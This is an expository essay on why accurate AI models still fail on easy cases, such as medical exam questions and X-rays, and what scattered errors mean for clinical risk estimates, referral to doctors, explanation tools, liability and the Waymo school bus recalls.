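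Most exam scores also treat all errors as equally serious, though a wrong answer about a patient may be harmless or fatal. Japan's national exam partly accounts for this by including "taboo" options in about ten questions and failing any candidate who chooses more than three of them, regardless of total score. Accuracy by difficulty level doesn't measure how serious the errors are, so two models with identical error rates on easy cases could pose very different risks to patients.

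## Why do accurate models fail on easy cases?

A model that does very well on a medical licensing exam can still confuse left and right on an X-ray. Researchers have proposed several causes for errors like this, including the model's training text, the cues it relies on and irrelevant material in the prompt. Each explains only some errors on easy cases.

### Common and uncommon answers

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that this training affects how well models do on tasks that seem to have little to do with prediction. They expected models to do better when the task, the input or the correct answer was common in ordinary text, even where how common it was should make no difference.

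One test asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 got 51% of messages right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. This is probably because each word a model produces depends partly on the cipher and partly on what usually comes next in text, and the second influence can outweigh the first.

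Training models to reason at length has reduced but not removed this effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on the same task ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The model also produced more text for the unlikely ones. People might also find familiar sentences easier to decode, so part of the effect may not be unique to models.

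This cause can explain failures on easy but unusual cases. It might also explain the unnecessary bus in the division problem described earlier, since school problems about buses often require rounding up. But it doesn't explain why three models failed on the ordinary question of which of two events happened second.

### Skills that people learn together

Someone who can put words in alphabetical order can also put them in reverse order, because both tasks use the same knowledge. But a language model may learn the common task well and the rare one badly. McCoy and colleagues compared five such pairs, including acronyms made from the first or second letter of each word, and ciphers with a shift of 13 (common online) or 12 (rare). The models before o1 did much worse on the rare version of at least some of the tasks.

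On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the tasks. For acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one. But when every word in a list began with the letter "i", it sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. The gap between the two ciphers also returned when the messages were less likely. A model can therefore do equally well on two related tasks in an easy test but much better on one of them in a harder test. These tests of o1 didn't include people, so the claim that people's skills are more closely linked rests mainly on everyday experience.

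Models can also follow one instruction but fail a nearly identical one. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten versions of each of 541 simple instructions. For example, "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but its score fell to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%, when it had to succeed on all ten versions.

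If GPT-5 had failed each version independently at its original error rate, it would have passed all ten only about 66% of the time. Its failures therefore seem to cluster on certain instructions.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that often accompanies the right answer but isn't a good reason for it. The chest drain in the previous section's X-ray example is a shortcut. A model that relies on one will do well until the cue is missing or misleading, and such a case may be easy for a person who uses the real evidence.

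In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by altering medical questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. These are GPT-5's results:

| Change to the questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
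| Remove the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| With no image, shuffle the options | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| With no image, replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| With the image, replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Swap the image so that a different option becomes correct (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5 did much better than chance without the image, but only when the original wrong options were kept. It may have used patterns in how the options relate to each other, or it may have seen the questions in training, since many are online.

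Removing the image shows only that a shortcut is available, not that the model uses it when the image is present. The fourth row suggests that the image helps, because GPT-5 could use it to rule out irrelevant options. The image swap is a more direct test. A model that relied on the new image should have changed its answer, but GPT-5 often didn't. However, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret, and they report no results for doctors on the altered questions.

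In tests with *ReMedQA*, a benchmark by Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), some models chose the correct answer from four options more than half the time even when the medical question was hidden. Models with medical training were no more consistent than general ones when the format of a question changed.

Shortcuts also occur in text. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) built *MortarBench* to test AI models on the work of mortgage loan officers. In one experiment, they added bank deposits that differed only in the sender's name and asked which could be of foreign origin. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged every deposit from a sender with an Arabic, Hindi or Chinese name and none from a sender with an English name. A competent loan officer should know that a name is weak evidence of where money came from.

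### Irrelevant text

Shortcuts can't easily explain why a model's answer changes when someone adds unrelated text to a question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of nonsense words before benchmark questions. They collected 20 answers to each question with this text and 20 without it.

Overall accuracy usually changed little, because the losses on some questions cancelled out gains on others. If a model's chance of success falls by 40 percentage points on one question and rises by 40 on another, its accuracy stays the same even though both results have changed a lot. The table shows results for MMLU-Pro, after subtracting an estimate of the per-question changes that chance alone would produce:

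| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy (points) | Average change per question, up or down (points) | Average fall on the worst-affected tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

A model's success rate on a question can fall by 47 points only if it normally solves that question at least 47% of the time. Mistral's largest losses were therefore on questions it could often solve.

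The affected questions differed from model to model. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between the changes on each question was zero, so knowing that one model starts to miss a question doesn't help predict whether another will. Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes either. A model's own uncertainty modestly predicted the size of a change (a rank correlation of 0.21) but not its direction.

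Working step by step reduced GPT-4.1's average fall on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors at its high reasoning setting, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

We don't know why meaningless text has this effect. Models tend to repeat words from their prompts, but these made-up words had almost nothing in common with the questions or answers. The study didn't rank questions by how hard people find them, so we can't tell whether the affected ones would be easy for people.

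Text that looks relevant can do more damage. The economics exam experiment, *Wrong and More Confident*, added a short passage to each of 60 problems. The passage sounded relevant but changed neither the solution nor the answer. It lowered the accuracy of 37 of the 38 models, by 12.3 percentage points on average. The table groups the problems by how hard each model had rated them without the passage:

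| Model's own difficulty rating | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Share of correct answers lost | Problems the model never solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% | 13% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% | 20% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% | 42% |

The passage did the most harm on the problems that models rated easiest, where accuracy fell by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 on those they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model can't do worse on a problem that it never solves. Without the problems that a model solved less than half the time, the link between rated difficulty and harm was half as strong and no longer statistically significant. The models' ratings also may not match what people find difficult.

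Reasoning seemed to protect models less in the economics experiment. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for meaningless text, because Zhang and colleagues compared the same model with more and less reasoning, while the economics experiment compared different models. Nonsense may also be easier for a reasoning model to ignore than a plausible passage.

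### Random and repeatable errors

A model's errors can be random, meaning it would probably get the question right on another attempt, or repeatable, meaning it makes the same mistake on every problem of the same kind.

MortarBench can help to separate them because it has two versions of each problem, with different bank statements but the same question and the same intended answer. Toles and colleagues calculated how much more likely a model was to fail the second version after failing the first:

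Risk ratio = P(second wrong | first wrong) / P(second wrong | first right)

Without any added tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to fail the second version of a problem after failing the first as after passing it. For the other models, this ratio was between 3.0 and 6.8. It would be 1 if errors were independent and equally likely on every problem. Gemini got about 23% of all answers wrong. Assuming the two versions were equally hard, this implies that it failed the second version about 76% of the time after failing the first, and about 7% after passing it.

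The ratio alone doesn't prove Toles and colleagues' conclusion that the vast majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others. Its ratio would be 3, the same as the lowest in the study, even though all its errors would be due to chance.

Gemini's ratio is harder to attribute to guessing, and its written reasoning is more direct evidence of false assumptions. For example, it treated all wire transfers as international, which would cause the same error on any bank statement with a domestic wire transfer.

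A common remedy for errors is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. The table shows how well this works for yes-or-no questions if the attempts are independent:

| Chance that a single answer is right | Majority of 5 answers is right | Majority of 15 answers is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |

Majority voting helps only on questions the model usually gets right. On questions it usually gets wrong, voting makes a wrong final answer more likely. For example, two models can both be 80% accurate, one because it has an 80% chance of being right on every question, and the other because it always solves 80% of the questions and always misses the rest. A majority vote over 15 answers raises the first model's accuracy to 99.6% but leaves the second at 80%.

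When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can sometimes correct a model that is usually wrong, if its wrong answers differ from each other. A reliable check can do more, because only one of the model's responses has to be correct. Of the remedies Dong and colleagues tried, generating several responses and rejecting the bad ones worked best. With this method, a small model, Qwen3-4B, outperformed the best open-weight model in their tests. The method suits instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. But even a perfect check can't help with an error that the model makes in every response.

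The economics experiment found signs of both kinds of error. The misleading passage made models with no reasoning mode slightly more likely to repeat the same answer, even as their accuracy fell, while it made reasoning models slightly less consistent. Both changes were under two points on a 100-point consistency scale.

### When a better model loses an easy case

A more accurate model can fail questions that a weaker one answered correctly. Suppose an old model solves 80 of 100 questions and a new one solves 85. The new model could have solved the same 80 plus five more, or it could have solved all 20 that the old model missed and failed 15 that the old model solved.

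*Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh et al., 2022) showed that such losses can be systematic. It tracked how image-recognition models did on individual pictures as their overall accuracy improved, and found that the better models did worse on some pictures. In a photograph of a Dalmatian with a football, only the more accurate models recognised the ball, which led them away from the expected label, "Dalmatian".

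That picture is ambiguous, so the researchers also collected 1,000 pictures that a separate, stronger model could label correctly. As standard models' accuracy on the usual test rose from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on these pictures fell by about 20 percentage points.

In the Rasch model, greater ability always raises the chance of success, so the model can't represent this result. Kaplun and colleagues proved that some other simplified theories of learning make the same prediction.

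However, they chose the 1,000 pictures that showed the effect most strongly, so we can't tell from the result how common the effect is. It also almost disappeared in models that had first trained on a larger collection of images. Today's language models all have extensive initial training, so it's unclear how far the finding applies to them.

Later studies show that language models do stop solving some items they once solved, though the studies don't show as steady a decline. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that updated models failed on items the old ones had handled, especially when the overall improvement was small. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested small open-weight models on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, each updated model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125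 problems that the old model had solved.

Qwen3 failed some easy problems that its predecessor, Qwen2.5, had solved. One asked for the weekly income of a teacher who has five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the income from 13 classes instead of 33, apparently because it counted the weekday classes for only one day.

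The old model's uncertainty didn't fully explain which questions it got right but the updated model got wrong. But Sheng and Lu used only one answer per question from each model, and they switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. Some of these losses may therefore reflect questions that both models answered unreliably, rather than abilities lost in the update.

### Does robustness rise with performance?

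The most optimistic view is that these problems go away as models master a task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from six benchmarks, each in 24 versions that differed in details such as wording, worked examples and random added characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to every version. Across models and benchmarks, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

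This is good evidence that inconsistency tends to shrink as performance improves. Some of the relationship is automatic, since a model that gets every version right must also be consistent. But the models were more consistent than their accuracy alone would explain. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, they were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers to 81% to 94% of reviews. If their errors had been independent, they would have given consistent answers to only 33% to 54%.

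The same figures show that models that have mastered a task still make errors on easy cases. Between 6% and 19% of the reviews received inconsistent answers. Only two answers are valid, so at least one response to each of those reviews must have been wrong or invalid. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because a model that repeats one mistake 24 times counts as robust.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, largely solved tasks. That claim seems too strong for uses where an occasional error on an easy case has serious consequences. They tested no closed models and made only minor changes to the prompt. Their main comparison is also between whole benchmarks, so it can't show which questions within a benchmark a model will miss.

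Zhang and colleagues also found that performance and robustness don't always improve together. GPT-5.5 was both accurate and relatively stable. But training the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to be an assistant raised its accuracy on a general knowledge test only from 72.5% to 73.8%, while the damage from meaningless text on the worst-affected tenth of questions grew from 13.7 to 21.3 points.

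## What do scattered errors do to risk assessment and to the explanation of failures?

Before a clinic starts using a model, someone has to estimate how often it will be wrong and how much harm its errors will do. After an error, someone has to explain what went wrong and judge whether it is likely to happen again. Knowing how difficult the cases are helps with both tasks if the model fails mainly on hard cases, but helps little if its errors are scattered across easy and hard ones.

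### From the test to the clinic

Models A, B and C from the first section each got 95% of their test cases right, but the test had equal numbers of cases at all five difficulty levels. Suppose a clinic sees mostly easy cases, with 60% of its patients at level 1, 25% at level 2, 10% at level 3, 4% at level 4 and 1% at level 5. If each model's error rate at each level is the same as on the test, these are the errors we would expect in 10,000 patients:

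| Level | Patients | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 6,000 | 0 | 300 | 540 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0 | 125 | 75 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 (hardest) | 100 | 22.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 10,000 | 32.5 | 500 | 658 |
| Error rate | | 0.3% | 5% | 6.6% |

The three models tied on the test, but C would make about 20 times as many errors as A in the clinic.

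Weak monotonicity is useful here because it guarantees that a model's overall error rate won't rise when its cases get easier. Let S₂ be the share of cases at level 2 or harder, S₃ the share at level 3 or harder, and so on. A mix is easier than another if none of these shares is larger and at least one is smaller. The overall error rate is:

e₁ + (e₂ − e₁)S₂ + (e₃ − e₂)S₃ + (e₄ − e₃)S₄ + (e₅ − e₄)S₅

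If a model satisfies weak monotonicity, none of the differences in brackets is negative, so the total can't rise when the shares fall. For model A, the formula reduces to 2.5% × S₄ + 20% × S₅. This gives 5% on the test, where S₄ is 40% and S₅ is 20%, and 0.325% in the clinic, where they are 5% and 1%. For model C, e₂ − e₁ is −6%, so replacing harder cases with level 1 cases can raise the overall error rate.

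An evaluator who tests a model on unusually hard cases may assume that it will do at least as well in ordinary use. That assumption is right for A and B but wrong for C.

These calculations treat the test results as exact, but the clinic's error rate depends mostly on level 1, where the test had only 200 cases. Model A made no errors on them, but 200 error-free cases can't rule out a true error rate of about 1.5%. That rate would add 90 errors per 10,000 patients, nearly three times A's expected total. A clinic with mostly easy patients therefore needs a test with many more easy cases, even if the model gets nearly all of them right.

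### Sending the hardest cases to a doctor

A clinic might try to reduce its risk by letting the model handle levels 1 to 3 and sending levels 4 and 5 to a doctor. If the doctor is always right, this is how many errors the policy removes:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the test (1,000 cases) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Removed by referral | 50 (100%) | 20 (40%) | 22 (44%) |
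| Errors in the clinic (10,000 patients) | 32.5 | 500 | 658 |
| Removed by referral | 32.5 (100%) | 25 (5%) | 23 (3.5%) |

Referral seems fairly effective on the test even for B and C, but only because 40% of test cases go to the doctor, whereas only 5% of patients do in the clinic. The 500 referrals there remove a similar number of errors for each model, but leave no errors for A, 475 for B and 635 for C.

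In the clinic, 82% of Model C's errors are at level 1, so they are partly predictable. The clinic could avoid the level 1 errors by referring level 1 patients instead, but doctors would then see 6,000 of the 10,000 patients, which is most of the work the model was supposed to take over.

Doctors also make mistakes, especially on hard cases. If the doctor is wrong about 10% of patients at levels 4 and 5, referring both groups to the doctor would raise the clinic's errors with model A from 32.5 to 50. Referring only the level 5 patients would lower them to 20. Referral reduces errors only at levels where the doctor is wrong less often than the model.

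Referral can also affect how well the doctor does. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and an AI system made a separate prediction for each condition. The researchers picked out a set of predictions, about 89% of them wrong, and either showed them to clinicians or replaced them with a message that the model "defers to you". They also measured how clinicians did on the same conditions without AI:

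| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it wasn't one. The model still showed its predictions for the patient's other conditions, so the effect might be smaller if it referred the patient to the clinician for every condition. But a clinic can't assume that doctors will do as well on referred cases as they would without the model.

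### What each error costs

So far, we have counted every error equally. To include harm, we can calculate the expected loss per patient:

L = Σ sᵢ × eᵢ × cᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of patients at level i, eᵢ is the model's error rate at that level, cᵢ is the average loss from an error there, and Σ is the sum over all levels. The table shows the expected loss per 10,000 patients, without referral, under four assumptions about the loss from each error. Unless stated otherwise, an uncaught error counts as a loss of 1 and a caught error as 0.

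| Assumption | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People catch no errors | 32.5 | 500 | 658 |
| People catch 90% of errors at levels 1 to 3 | 32.5 | 72.5 | 86.5 |
| People catch 99% of errors at levels 1 to 3 | 32.5 | 29.8 | 29.4 |
| Each error at levels 1 to 3 costs 10 | 32.5 | 4,775 | 6,373 |

Models B and C can therefore be safer than A if people notice almost every error on easier cases. B makes 7.5 fewer errors than A at levels 4 and 5, so its expected loss is lower only if fewer than 7.5 of its other 475 errors go uncaught, which means people would have to catch more than 98% of them.

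Errors on easy cases sometimes do little harm. *A scalable physician-level deep learning algorithm detects universal trauma on pelvic radiographs* (2021) reports that its algorithm had few training images of hip dislocation, which lowers performance. Physicians rarely miss the conditions in the study, so a physician who also looks at the X-ray would probably correct the algorithm's mistake.

The same mistake is much more serious if nobody else checks the case. *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography* (2020) tested another algorithm on 587 pelvic X-rays from emergency departments, 267 of which showed a hip fracture. The reported percentages work out to 24 missed fractures for the algorithm alone and only two for physicians and the algorithm together. The physicians helped less with false alarms, which fell from 19 to 15.

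Errors on easy cases can also do more harm than errors on hard ones, because many easily recognised conditions are treatable. If an obvious fracture goes unnoticed, the patient misses out on a standard treatment that almost any doctor would have given. If the model misses a disease that most doctors would also have missed, the patient may be no worse off than without the model.

Errors at the same difficulty level can also have very different consequences. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022), an AI system misread 14 of 148 X-rays that more than 90% of radiologists had read correctly. Ten were false alarms, which might lead to an unnecessary scan or treatment, and four were missed abnormalities, which might leave a patient untreated.

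A model's average score gives only a rough idea of how often it makes dangerous errors. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, gave six language models from 2025 the same 54 difficult emergency cases three times each. Two emergency physicians scored the 972 answers and classed 44 as dangerous. The two models with the best average scores gave the fewest dangerous answers, five in total. But GPT-5.1 gave about as many dangerous answers as DeepSeek V3.1 (12 against 11), despite a clearly better average score (12.9 against 11.5 out of 15).

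### Is the overall error rate enough?

Someone might object that if a clinic measures the model's error rate on its own patients and the rate is low enough, the clinic doesn't need to know where the errors fall.

This is right if the mix of patients stays the same, every error is equally harmful, and the model handles every case. Comparing model A with a model H that has an error rate of 0.325% at every level shows what the overall rate leaves out. Both make 32.5 errors per 10,000 patients in the clinic.

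| Situation | Errors by model A | Errors by model H |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Present patients, with levels 4 and 5 sent to a perfect doctor | 0 | 30.9 |
| Patients spread evenly across the five levels | 500 | 32.5 |

Model A is much better if the clinic can refer its hardest patients, but the clinic would do much better with model H if it starts to receive more hard cases and can't refer them. Scattered errors are an advantage in the second situation because a change in the mix of difficulty levels can't raise the overall error rate if the rate is the same at every level. A clinic that plans to expand or change its referral policy therefore can't choose between the models by looking at its own error rate.

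A clinic that knows a model's error rate at each difficulty level can recalculate its risk when the mix of levels changes. The result can still be wrong if the mix of cases within a level also changes. For example, if all of the model's errors at level 1 are on one disease, and that disease becomes twice as common among level 1 patients, the error rate at that level doubles.

### Expected and unexpected errors

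When a model fails, the first question is whether the case was hard. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, developed a way to estimate this for new cases. They used the Rasch model to estimate each item's difficulty from the results of many AI systems on each of 18 benchmarks. They then trained a separate program to predict that difficulty from the item's features, such as the pixels in an image. If a capable system fails on an item with low predicted difficulty, the error is unexpected and probably has a cause other than difficulty.

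The predictions were good for 15 of the 18 benchmarks. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty was 0.91, but for a set of small colour photographs and two sets of texts, it was close to zero with almost every method tested. The approach also relies on model difficulty, so an error that most systems share counts as expected.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested the idea by altering 1,000 images of handwritten digits. A classifier that had trained on other, unaltered digits then tried to identify them:

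| Change to the images | Average predicted difficulty | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.07 | 0.2% |
| Watermark that gives away the answer | −3.09 | 0.0% |
| Slight blur | −3.05 | 0.8% |
| Medium blur | −2.75 | 17.0% |
| Strong blur | −2.45 | 76.5% |
| Changes designed to fool the classifier | −2.77 | 100.0% |

The classifier got 17% of the images with medium blur wrong and all of the images designed to fool it, although the two groups had nearly the same predicted difficulty. Difficulty can't account for that gap, so the researchers suggest using such mismatches to detect attacks.

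They treat the blurred images as a case where difficulty and errors rise together, as expected. Both did rise, but errors rose far more than the increase in difficulty predicts. In the Rasch model, if we treat all the images as equally hard, an increase in difficulty of 0.62, from −3.07 to −2.45, would raise an error rate of 0.2% to only about 0.4%. The actual rate was 76.5%. Most of the errors on strongly blurred images therefore need another explanation, perhaps that the classifier had never trained on blurred digits.

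### What "it was a hard case" explains

A case's difficulty can show where a model's next error is likely to be, provided that someone rated the cases before the model failed, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at a wrong answer. In the clinic, all of model A's errors are on patients at difficulty level 4 or 5, who make up only 5% of patients. Model B's errors are spread across the levels in the same proportions as the patients, so a case's difficulty doesn't help to predict them.

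When a model gets an easy case wrong, investigators have to look for a cause other than difficulty, and that cause may lead them to predict very different future errors. One of the X-rays in the radiology exam study showed Paget's disease, a bone disorder, in a patient's pelvis. The AI system called the X-ray normal, while 96% of radiologists read it correctly. The system's developers had never trained it to identify Paget's disease, so we can expect it to miss the disease in other patients too, however obvious the signs are.

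Other errors are harder to explain. The same system reported a fracture in a normal X-ray of a child's shoulder, which all 26 radiologists read correctly. It may have mistaken a growth plate, the gap where a child's bone is still growing, for a break. If this guess is right, the system should raise more false alarms on other children's X-rays than on adults', which researchers could check.

Some errors may have no cause that would help to predict the next one. In the emergency study, 34 combinations of model and case had at least one dangerous answer. In 31 of them, the model gave a dangerous answer in only one or two of its three attempts. One patient appeared to have had a stroke but had a tear in his aorta, which makes some stroke treatments potentially fatal. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro both reasoned correctly in two attempts, then recommended such a treatment in the third. The difficulty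 of these cases may explain why the risk of error was high, but it can't explain why a model failed on one attempt and not on another, because the case was the same each time.

### Do explanation tools supply the cause?

Some tools are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer. A common one for medical images is a heat map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the model. If these tools reliably revealed the causes of errors, errors on easy cases would be much less of a problem, because a clinician could see when an answer rested on the wrong evidence.

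Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain*, distinguish two ways to explain a model. Some models, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough to understand directly. For complex models, a second program usually produces an explanation afterwards by approximating what the model did. This approximation can be wrong for some cases and may not use the same features as the model. A clinician could therefore see a sensible explanation for an answer the model reached in some other way.

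Tests of explanation tools give mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8-point gain with the heat map could easily be due to chance.

Dermatologists benefited more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). The 76 dermatologists' average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. This is good evidence that explanations can help on average, but 20 dermatologists did worse with them, while 34 did better.

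Neither result shows that clinicians learned why the model was wrong. An explanation might improve accuracy by drawing attention to an important part of the image, even if it doesn't reveal any errors.

Many studies instead measure whether explanations increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten of them. Trust rose in five and didn't change significantly in three. In the other two, it rose or fell depending on the explanation. More trust is desirable only if the model is right. In one of the studies, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations.

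A lack of explanation can also cause problems. Amann and colleagues examined a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if the patient may be in cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more cases than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts didn't recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't. The dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, perhaps because many were false alarms and the system didn't show what had triggered them. The trial didn't test whether explanations would have helped.

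A heat map would also have helped little with the patient who had Paget's disease. It might have shown which parts of the pelvis influenced the model, but not that the disease was missing from its training. A list of the conditions the system could recognise would have been more useful. Researchers could test whether explanation tools can identify the causes of easy-case errors by giving clinicians a model with known faults, asking them what is wrong with it, and seeing whether they can predict its next errors.

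### Who has to answer for a foreseeable failure?

Clinicians usually make the final decision, so they may have to answer for errors they can't explain. In Copenhagen, the dispatcher remains responsible at all times. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, argue more generally that clinicians bear legal and ethical liability even though they may not be able to understand or challenge a model's output. Because the law differs between countries, this general claim doesn't settle who would be liable in a particular case.

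Errors on easy cases make it harder to assign responsibility. A doctor who accepts a model's wrong answer about a hard case can point out that many colleagues would have made the same mistake, but this defence isn't available for an obvious fracture. It seems fair to hold the doctor responsible if they examined the X-ray and had time to do it properly. It seems much less fair if the hospital introduced the model so that doctors wouldn't have to examine easy cases.

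ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, the same two things that the expected-loss formula combines. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers will also have to include in their instructions for use the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

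A gap in training, such as the one for Paget's disease, seems to fall clearly under these duties. It is less clear whether scattered errors do, because a developer can foresee that a model will miss some easy cases without knowing which ones. Neither the standard nor the Act specifically requires error rates by difficulty level. But a developer whose tests showed that model C was wrong on 9% of the easiest cases could hardly call those errors unforeseeable.

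Regulators also distinguish lower-risk software, whose advice a clinician can review independently, from higher-risk software that counts as a medical device. Being able to review the advice protects patients only if clinicians actually do so, including on easy cases. Liu, Liu and colleagues propose that assessments of high-risk medical AI cover the types of error a model makes and how consistent its answers are, as well as its accuracy.

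### Self-driving cars and school buses

Some self-driving cars have failed repeatedly in a situation that seems easy for people. U.S. drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a report that a Waymo robotaxi had failed to remain stopped for such a bus. Waymo later recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update, which all of them had received by November 17, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

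The case shows why an average safety record isn't enough. Stopped school buses are a small part of all driving, so a car could handle them badly and still have a low overall error rate. But a child may be crossing the road, so an error could do great harm. The investigation focused on this one kind of situation.

The Waymo case also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed at least five violations after Waymo assured the district that a software fix was in place. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

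Further incidents followed in January 2026. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one on January 12 in which a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and a person in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt. The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. It was one of six vehicles that passed the bus, and there was no crash. The car did refer its decision to a person, whose answer led to the violation.

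## How do people trust and supervise a model that fails on easy cases?

As the Waymo case shows, human supervision doesn't always prevent errors. Supervision makes a model safer only if people know when to doubt the model, and most people judge that from what they have already seen it get right or wrong.

### From one answer to the next

The Rasch model shows why it makes sense to expect a student who solves hard problems to solve easy ones too, and to doubt one who misses an easy question. Suppose a strong student has an ability of 2 and a weak one an ability of 0, while an easy question has a difficulty of −2 and a hard one a difficulty of 2:

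| Result | Strong student | Weak student | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the easy question | 1.8% | 11.9% | 6.6 times as likely for the weak student |
| Misses the hard question | 50.0% | 88.1% | 1.8 times as likely for the weak student |
| Solves the easy question | 98.2% | 88.1% | 1.1 times as likely for the strong student |
| Solves the hard question | 50.0% | 11.9% | 4.2 times as likely for the strong student |

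Failures on easy questions and successes on hard ones therefore reveal the most about a student. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, which they call "human projection". They used 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions and measured difficulty by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but its error rate, like model B's, was roughly flat across difficulty levels, at about one question in five.

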